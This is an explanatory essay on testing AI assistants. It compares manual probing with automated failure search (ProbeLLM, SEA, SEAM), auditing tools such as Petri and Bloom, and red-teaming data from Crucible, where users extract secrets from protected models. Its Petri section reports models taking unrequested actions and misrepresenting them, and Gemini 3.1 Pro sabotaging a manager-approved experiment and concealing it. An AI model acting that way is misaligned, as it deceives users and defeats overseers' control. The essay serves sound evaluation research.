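With the two false promises included, the failure rate is 8 in 20, or 40%. If the fault returned at that rate, six trials would have a 95% chance of showing it, assuming the grader always recognises it. The case measures capability until the developers fix the fault, and then becomes a regression test. They could also make `issue_refund` reject late orders, but the case would still be useful because the assistant might keep promising refunds that the tool refuses.

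Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who works on tools for law enforcement and similarly moves from informal to structured testing. The data scientist tries prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generates many more responses with different prompts, models and settings, and gives users a spreadsheet of them to rate. Eleven of the 19 interviewees had tried to make their checks reusable in some way, but most said they hadn't got as far as they wanted.

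### Anecdote, bias and repeatability

A single strange transcript from manual probing shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. That is enough to justify action if the assistant has given out a stranger's address. For less serious failures, the shop can estimate the frequency by combining the two methods described above. If two of the 400 random conversations contain a false claim of recent delivery, and the assistant wrongly pays out on 30% of such claims, about 0.15% of conversations end in a wrong refund. At 1,000 conversations a day, that is one or two wrong refunds daily. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two conversations.

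Probing is also biased towards what the tester thinks of. In the repeat experiment on jEdit, the 51 students found 40 different faults by exploring, but the average student found only five or six. Adding people may therefore help more than adding hours. Students who explored for longer found hardly any more faults (a correlation of 0.03), although slower students may have been less skilled. Afzal and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which combinations of testers found more faults than combinations of techniques.

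A tester's background also affects how the model responds. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote coding problems to suit imagined users and had model judges compare the answers from each user's point of view. When the judges took a beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat the small open model GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of comparisons on the original problems, but in 77% on the personalised ones. Rewriting the problems without personal details raised the figure only to 6%. Real beginners might choose differently from the model judges, but the experiment suggests that an engineer who tests in their usual writing style may learn little about how the assistant treats a confused first-time customer. The shop could invite support staff, a new employee and someone who writes in a second language to test the assistant too.

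Nobody can repeat a session exactly, because each message depends on the last reply and the replies vary. But testers can replay the saved conversations, and a second person can read them for anything the first one missed. Poor records are a more serious problem. One interviewee in van der Maden and colleagues' study said their evaluations hadn't been systematic and so had "not fed into the design at all". Students in the jEdit experiments complained that keeping a log interrupted their testing, a problem that automatic transcripts mostly remove.

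Anthropic lists tired reviewers and uneven coverage among the drawbacks of reading transcripts by hand. Some of the students got lost during their sessions and didn't know what to test next, and many wished they had prepared better. In the first jEdit experiment, students' opinions of how useful exploring had been for finding faults were unrelated to how many they had found, and in the repeat the relation was weak. So when a tester reports finding nothing in an hour with the assistant, the list of what they tried is better evidence than their confidence.

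## Can automated search replace human probing?

When the invented shop's assistant gives a wrong refund, a tester uses that answer to choose the next message. In automated probing, a program uses each result to choose the next input, usually with the help of another language model. A harness, by contrast, runs the same test cases whatever the answers are.

A simple version for the shop could look like this:

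```
tried = seed cases, each marked as failed or not
repeat 200 times:
    old     = choose(tried)
    new     = writer_model.change(old)      # new message, new order
    correct = refund_due(new.order, new.request)
    trial   = run_assistant(new.message, fresh copy of the shop)
    failed  = refund_table(trial) != correct
    tried.add(new, failed)
```

`refund_due` is the refund policy written as code, so the program can calculate the correct refund for an order nobody has placed. The program could find the gift-card fault overnight if the test shop includes gift cards. It would never report the assistant for blaming the courier, because the refund table would still be correct.

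The program can also report failures that aren't real. Suppose the writer model produces "I don't want my money back, just a new lid". If `refund_due` depends only on the delivery date, the expected refund is 40.00, and the program counts the assistant's correct behaviour as a failure.

### How the program chooses what to try

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a program that divides a limited number of attempts between new topics and known weak spots. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing software:

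1. Put questions from a public benchmark to the model until it has got several wrong. These failures are the starting points.
2. Choose a strategy. "Macro" writes a question on a topic unlike those already tried, and "Micro" changes a detail in an earlier question.
3. Choose which earlier question to build on.
4. Have a language model write the new question and work out the correct answer, with Python and web search as tools.
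5. Put the question to the model, have a judge compare its answer with the correct one, and update the counts.

Steps 2 and 3 both pick the option with the highest score:

```
score = E/N + β · sqrt( ln(P) / N )

N: new questions that this option has produced
E: how many of those the model got wrong
P: new questions from all the competing options
β: how strongly to favour neglected options
```

Suppose the shop's program uses this formula with β set to 1. It has built 20 messages on a false delivery date, six of which led to failures, and four on a gift card, none of which did. The false date scores 0.70 and the gift card 0.89, so the next message is about a gift card. If three more gift-card messages produce no failure, the gift card's score drops to 0.69 and the program returns to false dates, which now score 0.71.

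Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 new questions based on each of five benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong. The program searches for failures, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. They do show progress when the method stays the same. In a separate series on four of the benchmarks, GPT-3.5-turbo got 75% wrong on average and GPT-5.2 got 29%.

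The program then groups failures by how the model went wrong. On the four models that Huang and colleagues compared in detail, it found 10 to 19 groups, while the original benchmarks produced two to six. Few groups contained failures from both sources, so the search found many kinds of failure that the benchmarks had not. But on five models, 32% to 51% of the cases didn't fit any group.

### Following errors through Wikipedia

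*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents SEA, a program that searches for gaps in a model's factual knowledge. It starts with 40 paragraphs from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each. If the tested model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, SEA looks for similar paragraphs and tests the model on 40 of them in the next round. It stops searching from a paragraph when the similar paragraphs it led to produce few errors.

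Over 20 rounds, SEA tested models with 20,000 questions from a collection of 28.8 million paragraphs. Choosing paragraphs by their similarity to earlier errors steadily raised the error rate, while choosing them at random barely changed it. Across eight models, SEA's average error rate was 38%, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier method that builds difficult tests from Wikipedia topics. Each error also cost about a ninth as much to find with SEA.

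The study also reports finding 40.7 times as many errors as a second method, Automated Capability Discovery, but that ratio compares failed tasks with failed paragraphs, so it is weak evidence about which method is better. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the initial paragraphs affect the results. A program that always moves to similar material can explore one weak area thoroughly and never reach another.

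### Feedback or just more attempts?

A program that tries twice will usually find more failures than a program that tries once, even if it doesn't use the result of the first attempt. *SEAM* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the extra attempt from the effect of learning from the first. SEAM tests models that read images for hallucinations, which are claims that the image doesn't support. A checking model rejects invalid questions before they reach the tested model, and SEAM repairs them. If a question is valid but the tested model answers it well, SEAM revises the question and tries once more.

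SEAM also turns its record of past attempts into rules for writing later questions. In one case, an early question about a beach photograph mentioned a chair that wasn't there, and the model correctly rejected it. After the rules changed, SEAM wrote a question about a kiteboard, which was also absent but plausible beside the kite in the picture, and the model hallucinated.

These are the averages for four models on 1,200 images that SEAM had not used for learning:

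| Version | Images with a valid question | Images where a valid question exposed a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 74.7% | 14.9% |
| Up to two attempts, with feedback | 97.9% | 24.3% |
| The same, with revised rules | 98.8% | 27.7% |

About half of the gain from feedback seems to have come from repairing invalid questions. Among valid questions alone, the success rate rose from 20% to 25%, and then to 28% with the revised rules.

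Extra attempts explain only a small part of the improvement. Across 300 images, two independent attempts exposed hallucinations in GPT-5.2 on 17.3%, and two attempts with feedback did so on 28.7%. For Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 12.7% and 19.3%. This is good evidence that choosing the next question based on the last answer is useful in itself, as human testers have long assumed.

### How many of the failures are real?

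All three studies had people check samples of the questions or verdicts:

| System | What people checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | The question has an answer | 93.6% |
| ProbeLLM | The reference answer is correct | 93.6% |
| ProbeLLM | The judge's verdict is correct | 100% |
| SEA | The answer is in the source paragraph and matches it | 100% |
| SEAM | A question that the checking model approved is valid | 95.1% |
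| SEAM | A hallucination that the judge reported is real | 97.4% |

SEA's perfect result on 1,000 questions shows only that the answers match Wikipedia. An ambiguous question or a mistake in Wikipedia could still make a correct model appear wrong.

A small share of bad questions matters more as models improve, as with CORE-Bench's grading errors. If 6.4% of ProbeLLM's reference answers were wrong and each made a correct model appear to fail, about 9% of reported failures would be false for a model marked wrong on 75% of questions. For GPT-5.2, marked wrong on 29%, the share would be about 22%.

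Bad questions also make it hard to tell which program searches best. When Huang and colleagues replaced the model that writes the questions, all four models they tested had higher average error rates on questions from Llama 3.3 70B than on questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2's rates were 46% and 32%. The older Llama model may have been better at finding weaknesses, or it may have written more questions with wrong answers. The error rate can't distinguish the two, so someone has to check a sample of the questions each model wrote.

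### Auditors that hold conversations

Some failures appear only after several turns, or when the model has tools and a reason to misuse them. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses a model called the auditor to explore such situations. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of what to investigate. The auditor simulates the user and the results of tool calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Judge models then score the transcripts, and people review the most concerning ones.

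Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds. Each of two auditors ran every seed once, giving 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Researchers who read its transcripts found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when the user asked.

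A low score can be misleading. Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise a test, partly by placing opportunities for bad behaviour later and less prominently. Several models then took fewer unrequested actions, but the transcripts suggest that some had missed the opportunity. The filter for implausible auditor messages also lets some through and rejects some plausible ones. Simulation remains a weakness, although *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) raised a measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

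More recently, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) devised scenarios, ran them in Petri and reviewed the transcripts by hand for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI project objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

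A model that showed no concealment in 20 runs could still have a true concealment rate of up to 16%. The researchers had also refined the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to make it fail.

Bloom, a related tool, measures a behaviour that somebody has already named. It turns a description of the behaviour into many scenarios, runs them and scores the results. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Bloom* by comparing ordinary models with versions whose system prompts gave them one of ten odd habits. Bloom separated the two versions for every habit except self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as common in the ordinary model as in the altered one.

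Scores from Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. In the few cases of major disagreement, Gupta and colleagues found no consistent error. Some of those transcripts were highly technical, and others showed behaviour that people could reasonably interpret either way. The choice of auditor had a larger effect. For one habit, the altered and ordinary models differed by one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but by about six points with other auditors. A team that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit was barely present.

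Petri has since moved to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, to keep it independent of any AI company. According to Anthropic, Petri's third version includes Bloom, and an add-on runs audits with a model's real system prompt and scaffold. Together, Petri and Bloom cover two stages of the manual process described earlier: finding a strange behaviour and then estimating how often it occurs.

### Automated and manual attacks compared

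In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) directly compared people and programs at red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Their data come from Crucible, a public platform where users try to make protected language models break a rule, usually by revealing a secret. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

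The researchers sorted sessions into manual and automated ones, using simple rules, a trained classifier and two language models. They then counted how often a user who tried a challenge eventually solved it:

| Approach | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |
| Automated only | 76.9% |
| Both manual and automated sessions | 63.1% |

About 5% of cases involved automation. It had a higher success rate than manual work on 25 of the 30 challenges, and Mulla and colleagues report that it did best on tasks that called for systematic exploration or pattern matching. Manual work sometimes did better on tasks that called for creative reasoning, but the evidence for this is weak because fewer than 20 users tried automation on any of the five challenges where manual work did better.

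Success on Crucible is unambiguous because the platform verifies the secret automatically. A program can therefore check each attempt immediately and make hundreds more without anyone reading the replies. In the shop, a program can check for a wrong refund in the same way, but not for a misleading sentence about the courier.

The main reason for caution is that automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual ones averaged 8. Across the whole platform, about 2% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, independently of the others, eight attempts would include at least one success 15% of the time, and 472 attempts almost always would. The real challenges varied widely in difficulty, but by this calculation, volume alone could produce a larger gap than the one observed.

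The sorting method adds to this problem. Its first rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who lost interest after three attempts would usually count as a manual failure. Users also chose their own approach, and those able to write an attack program probably knew more about the subject and cared more about solving the challenge. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar people to each method and report success for equal time, cost and numbers of attempts.

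Successful manual users were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation. But few users would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes, so this doesn't show that people are quicker at the same task. The study also gives a manual solving time for one challenge that, according to its own table, nobody solved manually.

SEAM provides a more controlled comparison with tests made in advance. Zhang and colleagues compared it with three existing benchmarks, one of which relied on human annotation, and matched the images, types of hallucination and number of questions. SEAM exposed more hallucinations in all 12 comparisons. On GPT-5.2, for example, it exposed hallucinations on 38% of images, compared with 11% for the benchmark POPE. But SEAM had already adapted its rules to each model on other images, while the benchmark questions were fixed.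 Its advantage over fixed tests therefore does not show that it would outperform a person who also adapts.

### Will capable models take over the rest?

The strongest argument for replacement is that people don't have enough time to probe everything. When Anthropic released Petri, it argued that the range of possible behaviours far exceeds what researchers can test by hand. Automated probing should also improve as models do. When Zhang and colleagues changed the model that wrote SEAM's questions, the share of images that exposed a hallucination in GPT-5.2 rose from 21% with the small Qwen3.5-4B to 28% with Qwen3.6-Plus and 43% with Claude Opus 5.5. Each figure is based on only 100 images, and no one separately checked the questions in this experiment, so part of the increase could be chance or error. But the increase is consistent with Anthropic's experience with Claude Code, where an automated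 reviewer found the idle-session bug when running on a newer model and missed it on an older one.

The argument against replacing human probing is that an automated search depends on the seeds, judge and definition of failure its designers chose, so it can't find what they left out. The evidence for this is stronger for some of the three than for others.

The point about seeds is the weakest part of the objection. ProbeLLM found many groups of failures that were absent from the benchmarks it started with, and its Macro strategy is designed to move beyond familiar topics. Seeds still influence the result, as SEA's dependence on its first paragraphs shows. But human testers also start from a few ideas, and each of the students who explored jEdit found only a small share of the faults.

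The judge is a more serious constraint because it determines which results the program follows up. If the judge wrongly marks "let me see what I can do" as harmless, the program counts the reply as a pass and searches elsewhere. People can catch such errors only if they also check replies that passed.

The hardest limit for automated search to escape is its definition of failure. ProbeLLM accepts only questions with a definite answer. SEAM rewrites its rules for asking questions, but it looks for ten types of hallucination that people chose, and their definitions stay fixed. Petri is broader, since its judges score many qualities and a seed can describe almost any situation. But those qualities might not cover OpenAI's goblins, which were harmless in any single reply.

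Automated search may be able to find failures that no one has defined in advance if its instructions are broad enough. OpenAI says an open-ended audit would have caught "calculator hacking" before release. This is some evidence that such a search can work, but it concerns a single failure that OpenAI already knew about, and the company has not said how many harmless oddities the audit would also have reported.

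Much of the work of a manual session is already automatic:

| Task | How far programs do it now |
|---|---|
| Varying a known failure | Routine in ProbeLLM, SEA and SEAM |
| Moving to topics nobody has tried | ProbeLLM does this for questions with definite answers |
| Playing a user over many turns | Petri and Bloom do this, with imperfect realism |
| Reading transcripts for the first time | Judges do this, and people review the most concerning ones |
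| Sorting failures into types | ProbeLLM does this but leaves many cases unsorted |
| Estimating how often a behaviour occurs | Bloom does this once someone has described the behaviour |
| Choosing what to investigate | Bloom writes its own scenarios, but people supply the behaviour |
| Deciding what counts as a failure | People still do most of this |

The first six tasks take up most of the hours in a manual session, so measured by time, replacement is well under way. The last two take less time but determine what the first six can find. When Anthropic expanded Petri's library, most of the effort went into thinking of possible behaviours and situations, and researchers then read the resulting transcripts to revise the seeds.

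Models may learn to do this too. To find out, researchers could give people and an automated auditor the same new version of a product without telling either what to look for. Reviewers would then judge the findings without knowing which came from the auditor. They would also need to count false reports, because a program that flags every unusual reply would find the goblins but also flag thousands of replies that nobody wants to fix.
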